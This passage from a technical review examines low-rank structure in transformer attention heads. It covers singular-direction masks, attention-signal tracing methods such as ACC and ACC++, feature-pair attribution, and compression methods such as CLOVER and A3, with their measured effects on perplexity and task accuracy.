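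The direction with the highest mask of the three is only the 28th largest, so even a truncation that kept 20 directions would drop it. This is stronger evidence against truncation than the communication channels, which were all among the top seven OV directions of their heads. The largest direction is also useful, because it gives the first token a score 20 to 25 times larger than any other token's, which makes that token a likely attention sink.

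The evidence for the roles consists mostly of average scores and examples. On average, the seventh direction adds 3.52 to the scores of names and objects and subtracts 4.44 from those of action words. In the examples, the 28th direction adds about 4–5.7 to the scores of names on first mention and about 2–3.7 on second mention. But it also adds 2.9–3.9 to the score of "and", more than it adds for some of the names, so Ahmad and colleagues' label for it, "entity salience", fits only loosely.

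The task also requires choosing between names, as well as distinguishing them from verbs. In "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to", the seventh direction adds 2.87 to the score of "Jerry" and 2.78 to that of "Mary", so it helps the head attend to the names but barely helps to choose between them. In head 10.0, the 20th direction favours the correct name in about 54–59% of cases. Ahmad and colleagues interpret this as a partial bias towards the right answer, but chance alone would give 50%.

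A direction with a recognisable role can also have a low mask. In the greater-than task, the 31st QK direction of head 9.1 always gives its highest score to the year token that the task requires, and its mask is 1. The 26th direction does the same on 91% of prompts, but its mask is 0.00003. The penalty could explain this, because once one direction draws enough attention to the year, keeping another raises the penalty more than it improves the output. The masks therefore describe one set of directions that is sufficient for the task, and another set might work about as well.

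### Swapping the gender directions

To test whether the gender directions affect the output, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the directions' input components on "he" prompts with the averages from "she" prompts, and vice versa. They added the resulting change to the final residual stream, in some runs after multiplying it by a constant. Here the logit difference is between the correct pronoun and the opposite one.

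| Multiplier | Logit difference on "he" prompts | Switched from "he" to "she" | Logit difference on "she" prompts | Switched from "she" to "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2.53 | – | 2.84 | – |
| 1 | −1.10 | 83.5% | 1.01 | 4.7% |
| 2 | −3.82 | 100% | −1.73 | 67.0% |
| 5 | −11.80 | 100% | −9.87 | 100% |

The multiplier of 1 is the most informative because it changes the directions by amounts the model itself produces. On "he" prompts, the swap reversed most predictions. On "she" prompts, it removed about two-thirds of the logit difference but reversed few predictions, so something else must also support "she". Larger multipliers reversed almost every prediction, but so would a hard enough push along any direction that separates the two pronouns. These results support a causal role for the gender directions as a group, though a smaller and less symmetrical one than the results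 with larger multipliers suggest.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully established what each direction causes, and that the computation may be spread over weaker directions too. They also note that their masks can only scale the singular vectors fixed by the SVD. If the model uses a direction halfway between two singular vectors, the mask has to keep both. Stochastic parameter decomposition, a method from the AI company Goodfire, avoids this restriction by learning the rank-one parts themselves, as does the method of Bushnaq and colleagues.

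### How close is a KL divergence of 0.2?

With natural logarithms, a KL divergence of 0.21 means that the masked model gives tokens drawn from the original model's distribution about 19% less probability than the original does, as a geometric average. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance between the two distributions to √(KL/2), so at most about 32% of the probability could move to other tokens.

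Whether such a change alters the answer depends on how confident the original model was. If the original model gives "Mary" 65% and "John" 35%, and the masked model reverses these figures, the prediction changes with a KL divergence of 0.19. The divergence is also about 0.2 when "Mary" falls from 99% to 78%, but the prediction stays the same. On IOI, the exact match was 0.77, meaning the most likely token changed on almost a quarter of the prompts, so both kinds of case could occur.

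A KL divergence of 0.21 therefore suggests that the model still behaves roughly as it did on IOI prompts when it keeps the selected directions and corrupted inputs fill in for the other OV and MLP directions. The match is much closer than one would expect if the task needed every direction equally, but not close enough for the masked model to replace the original. It also doesn't show that the masked model uses the same mechanism.

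It also applies only to IOI prompts, since Ahmad and colleagues fitted the masks to 1,000 of them and tested on 1,000 more. Even among these prompts, the penalty discourages keeping a direction that matters for only a few of them. Choosing the directions separately for each prompt would avoid that problem.

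## Tracing single prompts through selected directions

A researcher can also choose singular directions separately for each prompt, or even for each pair of tokens. Each attention score in GPT-2 small is the sum of 64 terms σ_i (u_i · x)(v_i · y), and a rank-k truncation keeps the same k terms for every pair. Franco and Crovella use the SVD of Ω, which includes the biases, and compare the terms themselves, so they can keep a direction with a small singular value if both tokens have large components along it. They hypothesize that a few terms will be noticeably larger than the rest when a head detects specific content in two tokens.

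### Choosing terms for one pair of tokens

For each pair, Franco and Crovella discard the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. To find this set, they add up the terms in order, starting with the most negative, and stop just before the total becomes positive. Only the largest positive terms remain.

The rule accounts for only one key token at a time, but softmax compares all of them. In an invented example, a head with four directions distributes attention between tokens A and B, and the scores need no further scaling.

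| Token | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 3 | Direction 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | −2 | −1 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 0 | −2 | −1 | 7 |

For token A, the rule keeps only direction 1, whose term equals A's score exactly because the terms for directions 2, 3 and 4 add up to zero. But direction 1 also adds 10 to B's score, so it cancels in the softmax. A gets 95% of the attention because of direction 2, which the rule discarded.

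The kept terms add up to at least the true score, since the discarded ones add up to zero or less. Their sum exceeds the score by less than the smallest kept term, because otherwise the rule would have discarded that term too. A close match between the sum and the score is therefore no evidence that the rule has found the right directions.

A small number of kept terms isn't strong evidence either. Suppose the 64 terms were independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their sum would have a standard deviation of 8. When the sum was 8, the rule would usually keep only four or five terms. Positive and negative terms cancel, so a few large ones can match the total even if the head has no special directions.

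### What Franco and Crovella found in GPT-2 small

They applied the rule to 256 IOI prompts of 14 to 20 tokens, built from 15 templates and 106 names. They analysed a head only where it placed more than half of its attention on one token, which they call "firing". They also left out attention to the first token, where heads often attend when they have no useful information to move. The results therefore don't cover these attention sinks or heads that spread their attention widely.

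The rule usually kept 20 or fewer of the 64 directions, and often just two or three. It also kept few on 256 excerpts from The Pile, a large collection of varied text. But the rule would keep few terms even from random numbers, so these counts alone are weak evidence of how many directions a head uses.

The consistency of the choices across prompts is better evidence. S-inhibition head 8.6 repeatedly used the same six or so directions, whereas a random selection would have differed each time. The choices also fit what the heads do. Duplicate-token head 3.0, which has to compare whole token identities, used a broad range of directions. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, mostly used one. Recognising an adjacent token may require only one direction, even though the head's OV matrix must pass on that token's identity.

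Directions that add the same amount to every score could also appear consistently. Franco and Crovella found that heads used a completely different set of directions when they were not firing, which is evidence against this explanation, but it is unclear how strong that evidence is. When a score is negative, all 64 terms add up to less than zero, so the rule as they define it would discard every term. They must have treated negative scores differently, probably by keeping the large negative terms, and this change of rule would explain part of the difference in directions.

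For name mover head 9.9, they selected the 12 directions that the rule had kept in at least 100 firings. The length of a token's projection onto the key-side directions cleanly separated names from other words. This suggests that the directions help the head attend to names, although the head also has to choose between the two names in the sentence.

### From directions to earlier heads

To find where a signal comes from, Franco and Crovella look at what each earlier head wrote into the two tokens. If o is a head's output at the query token, its contribution is

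Σ_i √σ_i (u_i · o),

summed over the kept directions. They use the v_i in the same way for the key token. This is only an estimate of the effect on the score, which would be Σ_i σ_i (u_i · o)(v_i · y). The estimate leaves out how large the other token's component is along each direction.

The trace keeps the fewest earlier heads whose contributions make up at least 70% of the total, then repeats the process for any of those heads that are firing. It needs only one run of the model per prompt and doesn't include MLP layers.

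Selecting directions made the traces much clearer. When the researchers measured contributions along all 64 directions, many heads seemed to influence the name movers, and the known connections did not stand out. When they used only the selected directions, S-inhibition head 8.6 stood out as an influence on name movers 9.9 and 10.0.

Removing connections that appeared in 170 prompts or fewer left 21 heads. These included 11 of the 16 heads in the known IOI circuit that the trace could have reached, for a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.69. The other ten may not all be mistakes, since the published circuit is incomplete. For example, the full trace included head 2.8, which attends to the verb and was not in the published circuit, and removing its signals affected the model's performance.

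### Removing and boosting the signals

To test a connection, Franco and Crovella projected the earlier head's output onto the directions that the later head used. They then subtracted the projection from the residual stream or added a second copy of it. The change reached all later components in a "global" intervention, but only the later head in a "local" one. As a control, they made the same changes using an equal number of directions chosen at random from those the rule had discarded.

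Removing a connection lowered the logit difference in almost every case tested, and boosting one generally raised it. Stronger connections usually had larger effects. Local interventions changed the residual stream very little, with cosine similarity between the original and altered streams generally above 0.999. These results are good evidence that many of the selected directions carry signals the model uses. However, the random control is less strict than it looks, because it matches the number of directions but not the length of the vector removed.

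Name mover 9.6 was an exception. Locally removing its incoming signals reduced its attention, as expected, but made the model favour the correct name more strongly. Boosting them had the opposite effect. A direction can therefore be important for a head's attention without helping the model do the task.

### Taking competing tokens into account

*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) introduced attention-causal communication (ACC), which compares each token with the others competing for an attention head's attention. ACC looks for a few earlier components and a small subspace such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components had not written into that subspace.

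Their poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, gives the measure that ACC uses in place of softmax. If a head can attend to d tokens with scores a_1, …, a_d, the relative attention on token s is its score minus the average of the others,

c_s = a_s − (1/(d − 1)) Σ_{j≠s} a_j.

This is linear, so the SVD splits it into one term per direction, just as it splits the score. ACC keeps the smallest set of directions whose terms add up to the total, then the smallest set of component contributions within those directions that also adds up to the total. In the example with tokens A and B, the terms for A would be 0, 3, 0 and 0, so ACC would correctly keep direction 2.

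If a token gets more than 1/d of the attention, its relative attention is always positive. Reducing its relative attention to zero or below therefore leaves the token with no more than an equal share.

The reverse isn't true, because the average gives irrelevant tokens as much weight as strong competitors. Suppose a head can attend to ten tokens. Token s has a score of 5, one competitor has 10, and the other eight have −5. The relative attention on s is about 8.3, yet softmax gives s less than 1% of the attention. ACC can therefore keep looking for signals to remove after the head has effectively stopped attending to the token, which makes its circuits larger than necessary.

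Franco and Crovella also applied ACC to attention sinks, which they had excluded from the earlier study. They found low-dimensional "control signals" that direct attention to the first token.

### ACC++

The successor, ACC++, works with the softmax directly. It comes from Franco and colleagues, whose method of moving rotary embeddings from the QK matrix to the token vectors appeared earlier.

1. Choose a head and a token to which it attends.
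2. Split the query token's residual-stream vector into the outputs of all earlier components (the embeddings, attention heads and MLP layers).
3. Project each output onto each left singular direction of W_QK. Every pair of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. For name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 small, this gives about 7,500 candidates.
4. Rank the candidates by how much they contribute to the attention weight.
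5. Remove them in that order, recalculating the attention each time, until the weight falls below a threshold τ.

The procedure for the key side is similar, but removing a candidate means subtracting what the component wrote along v_i from every token the head could attend to.

The ranking uses integrated gradients, a method that adds up a quantity's sensitivity to each input along a path. Here the path starts with all scores at zero and scales them up to their actual values. Let C_ij be candidate i's contribution to the score of token j, and p_j(t) the attention on token j when every score is multiplied by t. The attribution for the chosen token s is

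∫_0^1 p_s(t) [C_is − Σ_j C_ij p_j(t)] dt.

The bracket is the candidate's contribution to s minus its attention-weighted average contribution to all tokens. A candidate that adds the same amount to every score therefore gets an attribution of zero. The path starts with equal attention on all tokens, so the attributions of all candidates add up to the actual attention on s minus 1/d.

Franco and colleagues calculate the ranking once and don't update it as they remove signals, so the resulting set may not be the smallest possible. The threshold is τ = k/d, with k between 1.5 and 2.5. They chose this range because the distribution of attention weights multiplied by d bends there, separating nearly uniform attention from unusually concentrated attention. Their main IOI experiments use k = 2.5, so with 15 tokens the search stops when the weight falls below 17%. A lower threshold would give a larger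 circuit.

### Necessary and sufficient signals

ACC and ACC++ test whether a set of signals is necessary, meaning that removing it breaks the head's attention. A rank-k truncation tests whether the directions it keeps are sufficient to reproduce what the head does. The learned masks in the previous section also test sufficiency, though they rely partly on corrupted inputs.

A set can be necessary without being sufficient. In another invented example, a head chooses among three tokens using two directions.

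| Token | Term from direction 1 | Term from direction 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 5 |

A gets 98.7% of the attention. Direction 1 separates A from B, and direction 2 separates A from C. Removing either direction leaves A tied with one competitor at about 50%, so both are necessary. With k = 2.5, the ACC++ threshold for three tokens is 83%, so the search would stop after removing one direction. If each direction's signal came from a different component, the circuit would leave out a component that matters as much as the one it includes.

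The opposite can happen when signals are redundant. If two directions each raised A's score by 6 relative to a single competitor, either one alone would give A more than 99% of the attention, so neither would be necessary.

In simpler cases, the signals that ACC++ removes may be nearly sufficient. Suppose one token gets 90% of the attention and 14 others share the rest equally. If the removed signals favour that token equally over all 14, reducing its share to 17% removes about 3.8 of its 4.8-point lead in score. Those signals alone would give it 76% of the attention. Competing tokens rarely have equal scores, so this has to be checked for each head.

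Franco and Crovella's earlier rule nearly guarantees that the kept terms reproduce one score, but it chooses different directions for each pair of tokens, so it doesn't define a smaller head that could run on the whole prompt. Their experiments on individual connections tested the effects of removing and strengthening signals, not whether the kept directions could reproduce the attention pattern.

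### How small the circuits are

Franco and colleagues built a circuit for each prompt by starting from the components that directly favour the correct answer, then applying ACC++ to each relevant attention pattern in turn. The table compares average circuit sizes, where nodes are components and edges are signals between them.

| Task and model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
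|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gender pronouns, Gemma-2 2B | 121 | 8 | 806 | 7 |

GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, so the 205 nodes must count some components at more than one token position. The smaller circuits overlapped with previously published ones about as much as the ACC circuits did.

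Evaluating softmax directly probably accounts for much of the reduction, since ACC can remove signals that no longer affect attention. The stopping point may also contribute, because ACC guarantees that the token gets no more than 1/d of the attention, whereas ACC++ with k = 2.5 can stop when the token still gets almost 2.5/d.

Most ACC++ signals use just one singular direction, but each signal is only what one component sends to a head. Several components can send signals to the same head along different directions, so the attention pattern may still depend on many directions. The result therefore doesn't imply that a rank-one QK matrix would reproduce the pattern.

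The researchers also removed some of the selected signals during IOI runs to see whether they affected the model's answers as well as its attention. Removing these signals changed performance much more than removing random ones, while the residual stream's cosine similarity with the original stayed close to 0.99.

### Can people interpret the signals?

To find out whether individual signals have a recognisable meaning, Franco and colleagues collected token pairs from The Pile that strongly activated each signal and used a language model to write a short description of what they had in common. A language model acting as judge then assessed whether the description fitted each example in a mixture of strongly activating and random pairs. The researchers counted a signal as interpretable if the judge accepted the description significantly more often for the strongly activating pairs than for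 the random ones, after correcting for the number of tests.

| Model | Signals tested | Judged interpretable | Median accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 13,406 | 63% | 0.70 |
| Pythia-160M | 15,316 | 50% | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 22,223 | 31% | 0.60 |

Earlier work using a similar test reported a median accuracy of 0.76 for features from sparse autoencoders. The signals came from 100 IOI prompts per model, so many probably repeat the same connection on different prompts. The test shows that a description fits better than chance, but a vague description could pass, and passing doesn't show that the description explains what the signal does in the IOI task. Franco and colleagues also treat the descriptions as suggestive.

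### Different prompts, different signals

Choosing signals separately for each prompt revealed differences that an average would hide. In GPT-2 small, IOI circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the correct name came before or after the other name. In Pythia-160M, they formed smaller groups that corresponded to the wording of the sentence.

Name mover 9.9 appeared in both GPT-2 groups but received very different signals. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", where the correct name came second, four heads wrote a signal into "Kelly" that the language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". S-inhibition head 8.6 wrote the same feature into the final "to", and head 9.9 matched the two signals. When the correct name came first, head 9.9 relied on more general signals about parallel or repeated structures.

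The query-side signals to head 9.9 in the two groups had a negative cosine similarity. This fits the finding in *Talking Heads* that reversing the sign of an inhibition channel makes the head avoid the other name. Part of the difference between the circuits may therefore be a change of sign along shared directions rather than a separate mechanism.

Franco and colleagues found a similar mixture of shared and specific signals in mGPT, a multilingual model, on IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. The distance between two languages' circuits correlated with the syntactic distance between the languages (r = 0.83), but four languages give only six pairs to compare. Directions chosen on English prompts could miss some that the same head uses in French.

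### Pairs of learned features

The SVD gives each query direction exactly one key direction. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, allow any query feature to interact with any key feature. They work at Anthropic and use sparse autoencoders to write each residual-stream vector as a sum of features, a constant bias and an error:

x = Σ_i a_i f_i + b + r.

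Here a_i is the strength of feature f_i in the token, and r is the part of the vector that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Writing the key-side vector y in the same way, with strengths a'_j, and multiplying out x^T W_QK y gives a term for every pair of features,

a_i a'_j f_i^T W_QK f_j,

along with terms that involve the bias or the error. All of these terms together equal the exact score.

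Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Query-side features for "Mary" interact with key-side features for the token after "Mary", and features for the name of an aunt or uncle interact with each other. The cross terms between these two kinds of feature are weak, so the interaction has rank at least two. Kamath and colleagues call even this description a dramatic oversimplification because other feature pairs also contribute.

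They tested some of these explanations by changing features only where particular heads read them. In a shorter prompt about "Aunt Sally", they removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the key side of about 3–10% of the model's heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts. When they also froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. This suggests that other heads had been compensating, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small.

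Kamath and colleagues explain individual scores, so, as with Franco and Crovella's first rule, a large term may not explain why the head attended more to one token than another. They can inspect the terms for competing tokens by hand, including negative terms, but don't yet have an automatic way to find the important ones.

The error terms keep the sum exact but have no description. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues traced the model's attention to features that mark the correct answer. They couldn't fully determine how the model had computed those features, because error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens.

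ACC++ has no such error terms because it divides the score among the model's actual components and a complete set of singular directions. But between 37% and 69% of its signals failed the interpretability test, and its traces don't show what caused an MLP layer to produce a signal.

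## Truncation as a way to compress models

Engineers truncate attention matrices to make models smaller and faster. They usually truncate every head in a model at once, which interpretability experiments rarely do, so their results provide evidence of how much of the model's behaviour survives truncation across all heads. These results range from slightly worse predictions to unusable text. Much of this variation comes from what the engineers truncated and whether they took the model's activations into account.

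### Four meanings of "low rank"

Papers on compression use "low rank" for four different kinds of matrix. For a head of size d_head and a text of N tokens, where N is larger than d_head, they are:

| Matrix | Size | Largest possible rank | Depends on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK or OV product | d_model × d_model | d_head | No |
| Separate key or value matrix | d_head × d_model | d_head | No |
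| Keys or values computed on a text | N × d_head | d_head | Yes |
| Attention pattern | N × N | N | Yes |

If W_K has rank k, then W_QK has rank at most k and, ignoring biases, the keys on any text span at most k dimensions. But low-dimensional keys don't imply that W_K has low rank. A head's keys on a news article may lie close to a ten-dimensional subspace even though W_K has full rank, because the article's token vectors hardly vary along the other directions in W_K's row space. With rotary embeddings, keys that lie along one line before rotation can span many dimensions afterward.

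The attention pattern of a language model is never exactly low-rank. Softmax gives each token some attention to itself, and no token can attend to later ones, so the pattern is a triangular matrix with positive entries on the diagonal, which always has full rank. The low-rank methods that Serret and colleagues survey depend instead on many singular values being small.

### Low effective rank and failed generation

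Language models usually store the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them during text generation. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model needs this cache. They also counted the singular directions of each head's W_QK needed to keep 90% of its squared Frobenius norm. The average was 21.2 out of 64 in SmolLM2-135M, 20.0 out of 64 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 70.2 out of 256 in Gemma 3-4B-IT.

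They then reduced the rank of the key and value projections in the two smaller models and compared the generated text with the original.

| Rank kept, out of 64 | Tokens that match the original | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 100% | 0.0005 |
| 32 | 15% | 10.9 |
| Below 15 | 5–10% | Above 11 |

Qasim and colleagues report that the top 32 directions hold more than 95% of the spectral energy, but that dropping the rest ruins the output. They conclude that the low-rank structure cannot be used for lossy compression without degrading generation.

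However, Qasim and colleagues measured the spectra of the products but truncated the separate factors. If the 95% refers to W_QK, we can't infer from it how much of W_K or W_V remained. For example, if W_K has singular values of 10 and 1, and W_Q multiplies the corresponding coordinates by 0.1 and 10, the product has singular values of 1 and 10. Keeping the larger direction of W_K then preserves 99% of its squared norm but only 1% of the product's. The spectra also cover only the QK side, so truncating the value projections may account for much of the damage. Qasim and colleagues don't describe how they chose which directions to keep.

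Token match is also a strict measure, because after one different choice the two models continue from different texts. If nothing matched after the first difference, a truncated model that agreed with the original on 88% of next tokens would match only about 15% of a 50-token continuation, on average. The KL divergence suggests much greater damage. A model that gave every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. But this comparison is fair only if both models read the same text. If the researchers measured the divergence after the outputs had separated, the different contexts would have raised it too.

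### Plain truncation of the products

*CLOVER* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2024) truncated the products W_QK and W_OV themselves. It applied the SVD to both products in each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads, which have size 64, and dropped the same number of the smallest singular directions from every head. For comparison, it also dropped the smallest-norm coordinates of the stored query, key, value and output matrices, without an SVD. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2.

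| Dimensions kept per head | Largest singular directions | Largest stored coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 64 (original) | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| 56 | 15.9 | 33.8 |
| 48 | 17.5 | 78.4 |
| 32 | 35.1 | 338.9 |
| 16 | 187.4 | 708.8 |

The difference between the two methods supports decomposing the product, since a head can spread one important direction over many stored coordinates.

With half the directions removed, the probability the model assigns to the correct next token falls by a factor of about 2.4, as a geometric average. This is serious damage, but the model's predictions are still far from random. In sharp contrast, Qasim and colleagues report a collapse at the same nominal rank, though the two studies used different models, cuts and measures.

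Some models lose less when truncated. In Whisper-large-v3, a speech-recognition model, Meng and colleagues removed directions with singular values close to zero, which accounted for 56% of the QK parameters and 37% of the OV parameters. They counted one error in the truncated model's transcript of a single sample recording. This is weak evidence that the model stayed accurate in general, but heads with so many near-zero singular values are much closer to low-rank than the heads of GPT-2 small, whose singular values decline slowly.

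### Adding information about activations

Wong and colleagues compared their data-weighted truncation, A3, with two other methods on MPT-7B and MPT-30B, language models without rotary embeddings. CLOVER truncates the same products as A3 without using activation data, while Palu uses activation data but truncates the key and value matrices separately. The comparison helps separate the effect of using the data from the effect of truncating each product as a unit. The table shows perplexity on WikiText-2 after each method removed the same share of the parameters and the KV cache.

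| Share removed | MPT-7B, CLOVER | MPT-7B, Palu | MPT-7B, A3 | MPT-30B, CLOVER | MPT-30B, Palu | MPT-30B, A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 77.8 | 8.7 | 8.1 | 13.1 | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| 40% | 795 | 10.6 | 9.2 | 23.5 | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| 60% | 7,895 | 25.1 | 15.6 | 95.5 | 18.9 | 11.3 |
| 80% | 14,434 | 13,714 | 849 | 1,524 | 339 | 46.7 |

In these models, using the data matters more than decomposing the product. Palu cuts the factors and still does far better than CLOVER at most compression levels. A3, which combines data weighting with the products, does best at every level, and its lead over Palu grows as more is removed. Cutting the factors therefore probably doesn't explain the failure in SmolLM2 and Qwen by itself. If those cuts also ignored the data, that may have been the larger problem.

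Wong and colleagues still got clearly better results than CLOVER on MPT-7B when they used only partial information about the data, weighting the QK error by the second moments of the queries alone or the keys alone.

They estimated the weights from 128 passages of 2,048 tokens each, taken from SlimPajama, a large collection of mostly web text. The advantage also held on WikiText-2 and C4. This is some evidence against overfitting to the sample, but not a strong test, because SlimPajama contains Wikipedia articles and text from C4.

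Plain truncation harmed MPT-7B much more than GPT-2 XL at similar ratios, possibly because the inputs to MPT-7B's heads vary more unevenly across directions. That would make the size of a singular value a poorer guide to how much a direction contributes. The figures don't establish this, and they come from different research groups.

Neither CLOVER nor A3 can apply its QK truncation directly to models with rotary embeddings. In those models, A3 keeps some pairs of existing query and key coordinates, each with its rotation frequency, and drops the rest. A3's results for the Llama models therefore don't test whether the largest singular directions of W_QK are enough.

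### Low-rank queries and keys on one text

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Low Rank Attention for Long-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, report that low-rank queries and keys are usable in Qwen2.5-7B and a long-context version of LLaMA-3-8B. They analyzed activations instead of weights and found that the singular values of the query and key matrices computed on WikiText-2 fall quickly in both models.

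Their method, called LRQK, works in four steps:

1. While reading the prompt, it finds small matrices A_Q and A_K such that A_Q A_K^T approximates the attention scores QK^T. The same matrices also have to approximate Q and K after multiplication by a further matrix each.
2. For each new token, it uses the small matrices to estimate the scores of all earlier tokens.
3. It selects the tokens with the highest estimates, plus a fixed number of recent tokens.
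4. It retrieves the full keys and values of the selected tokens and computes attention from those.

As in Zhang's test of rank-32 scores, LRQK uses low-rank scores only to select tokens, and they do not determine how much attention each token receives. LRQK also fits its matrices to each prompt, while a truncated weight matrix is the same for every prompt. Because of these differences, LRQK's reported accuracy on long-context tests is compatible with the failure of truncated projections, even though it matches or exceeds that of other leading token-selection methods. The result shows that a few dimensions can identify promising tokens, but it does not show that they can reproduce the attention pattern.

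In *OjaKV*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) fitted a fixed subspace to keys and values from WikiText-2 and measured the share of the vectors' energy that fell outside it. The share was 0.035 on the calibration text and 0.255 on news articles. Updating the subspace with a short stretch of the news text reduced that second share to 0.097.

The updated subspace still differed considerably from the best one for the news articles. Their overlap, which is 1 for identical subspaces, rose only from 0.597 to 0.653. This measure weights every direction equally, but most of the energy may lie along a few of them. Two subspaces can therefore preserve similar amounts of the activations while containing rather different directions. For a researcher labeling each direction, the choice of subspace would matter more than the reconstruction error suggests.

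OjaKV also stores some tokens at full rank, choosing those whose scores with recent queries would change most if they were compressed. The rank used for the other tokens therefore doesn't have to be high enough for the few that compress badly.

### Learning to work with fewer directions

Further training can recover much of the performance lost to truncation. Meng and colleagues trained the attention layers of the truncated GPT-2 XL on 66 million tokens and left the other layers unchanged. This training lowered perplexity from 35.1 to 17.2 in the model with half its singular directions removed, and from 338.9 to 20.5 in the model with half its stored coordinates removed. These results show what heads of size 32 can learn, but they aren't evidence that the truncated heads had kept the original mechanism.

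In a more restricted experiment, Meng and colleagues fixed the singular vectors and trained only the biases and the singular values, which they put in a small matrix that can mix the directions. With 16 directions per head, this training reduced perplexity from 187.4 to 29.3. The top 16 directions can therefore support much better predictions than the truncated model makes, provided the model learns to combine them differently. The retrained head still reads from the same small subspace, but it no longer pairs each query direction with the key direction that the SVD gave it.

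Models can also learn under a low-rank constraint from the start. O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Key Value Attention*, trained models with 128 million to 6.3 billion parameters in which the heads of a layer share one key matrix and one value matrix. Each head h adds a low-rank correction, so its key matrix is

W_K^h = W_K^shared + B_h U_h^T.

The rank of the correction is roughly 0.4 times the head size. The models needed 45–53% of the usual KV cache and predicted held-out text slightly better than standard models at all four sizes. At 6.3 billion parameters, their loss was 2.288, compared with 2.319 for the standard model.

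The shared matrix has no rank limit, so a head's key matrix can still have full rank. Only the differences between heads are low-rank. The result suggests that heads can share much of what they read from the residual stream, but doesn't show that one can truncate the W_QK of an already trained head.

### When small directions matter and when removing them helps

The MPT-7B results are direct evidence that small singular directions can matter. The model's heads have size 128, so the 20% cut dropped only about the 26 smallest singular directions in each head, yet CLOVER's perplexity was almost ten times A3's. Some of the dropped directions must have been important for the model's predictions, at least in combination.

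*Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) uses random matrix theory, which predicts the singular values of a matrix of independent random numbers. For a 768 × 64 matrix whose entries have variance 1, nearly all of them should lie between about √768 − √64 = 19.7 and √768 + √64 = 35.7. A trained matrix may have singular values above or below the predicted range. A value well below it is as hard to attribute to chance as one well above it, so a small singular value does not show that the corresponding direction is noise.

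Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) found in *The Truth is in There* that removing the smaller singular components of selected weight matrices often improved language models' performance significantly, without further training. They called the method layer-selective rank reduction.

Later methods that compress whole models have mostly reduced accuracy instead. Wong and colleagues used A3 to compress four Llama models to two sizes each and ran five tests on every version. Accuracy fell in 39 of the 40 comparisons and rose by 0.3 percentage points in the other. They also compressed the MLP layers and did not search for matrices whose truncation might help, so their results don't contradict the earlier finding, but they suggest that the gains depend on choosing the right matrices. Researchers who choose matrices by trying many layers and ranks need separate questions to check that the improvement is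 real.

Better accuracy can also make a truncated model less faithful, as with one-hot attention in the bracket models. If the removed directions caused some of the original model's mistakes, we can't use the truncated model to explain those mistakes.

### From average loss to a particular mechanism

When a truncated model fails, the truncation has removed something the model needed. But if every head was truncated at once, the failure doesn't show which heads needed the directions they lost. Later heads may also fail only because truncation in earlier layers changed their inputs.

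*Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (Maurya, Lin et al., 2026) addresses a similar problem in combining several fine-tuned models into one. The method merges the components in order and fits each one to the activations of the partly merged model, so later components can correct earlier errors. This reduced the build-up of error across layers in the paper's experiments. The same procedure could make truncated models more accurate, but it would make individual heads harder to interpret, because each fitted head would compensate for errors elsewhere as well as do its original job.

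A small rise in average loss is weak evidence that a particular mechanism survived truncation, since an average can hide failures on a few tokens, as in the code-completion experiments. Suppose one token in 1,000 depends on a mechanism, and truncation divides the probability the model gives those tokens by 100. The average loss rises by ln(100)/1,000, or about 0.005, which raises a perplexity of 8.00 to 8.04. Researchers studying compression would count this as a success even though the mechanism had stopped working.

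Truncation can hurt performance on some tasks more than on others. When Wong and colleagues used A3 to remove 10% of LLaMA-3.1-8B, perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 6.3 to 7.9. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell only from 81.9% to 78.8%, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.2% to 23.9%. The larger drop doesn't necessarily mean that truncation destroyed a specific mathematical mechanism. Solving a mathematics problem usually takes several correct steps, so small errors can add up.

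Perplexity and task accuracy can rank two compressed models differently. When A3 and SVD-LLM each removed 20% of LLaMA-3.1-70B, A3 had lower perplexity on WikiText-2 (8.3 against 9.8) and SlimPajama. But it was less accurate on four of the five tests, including Winogrande, which measures whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to (68.8% against 77.3%). A3 was more accurate on GSM8K (49.5% against 30.4%). The two methods preserved different abilities, and the difference in perplexity did not show which ones.
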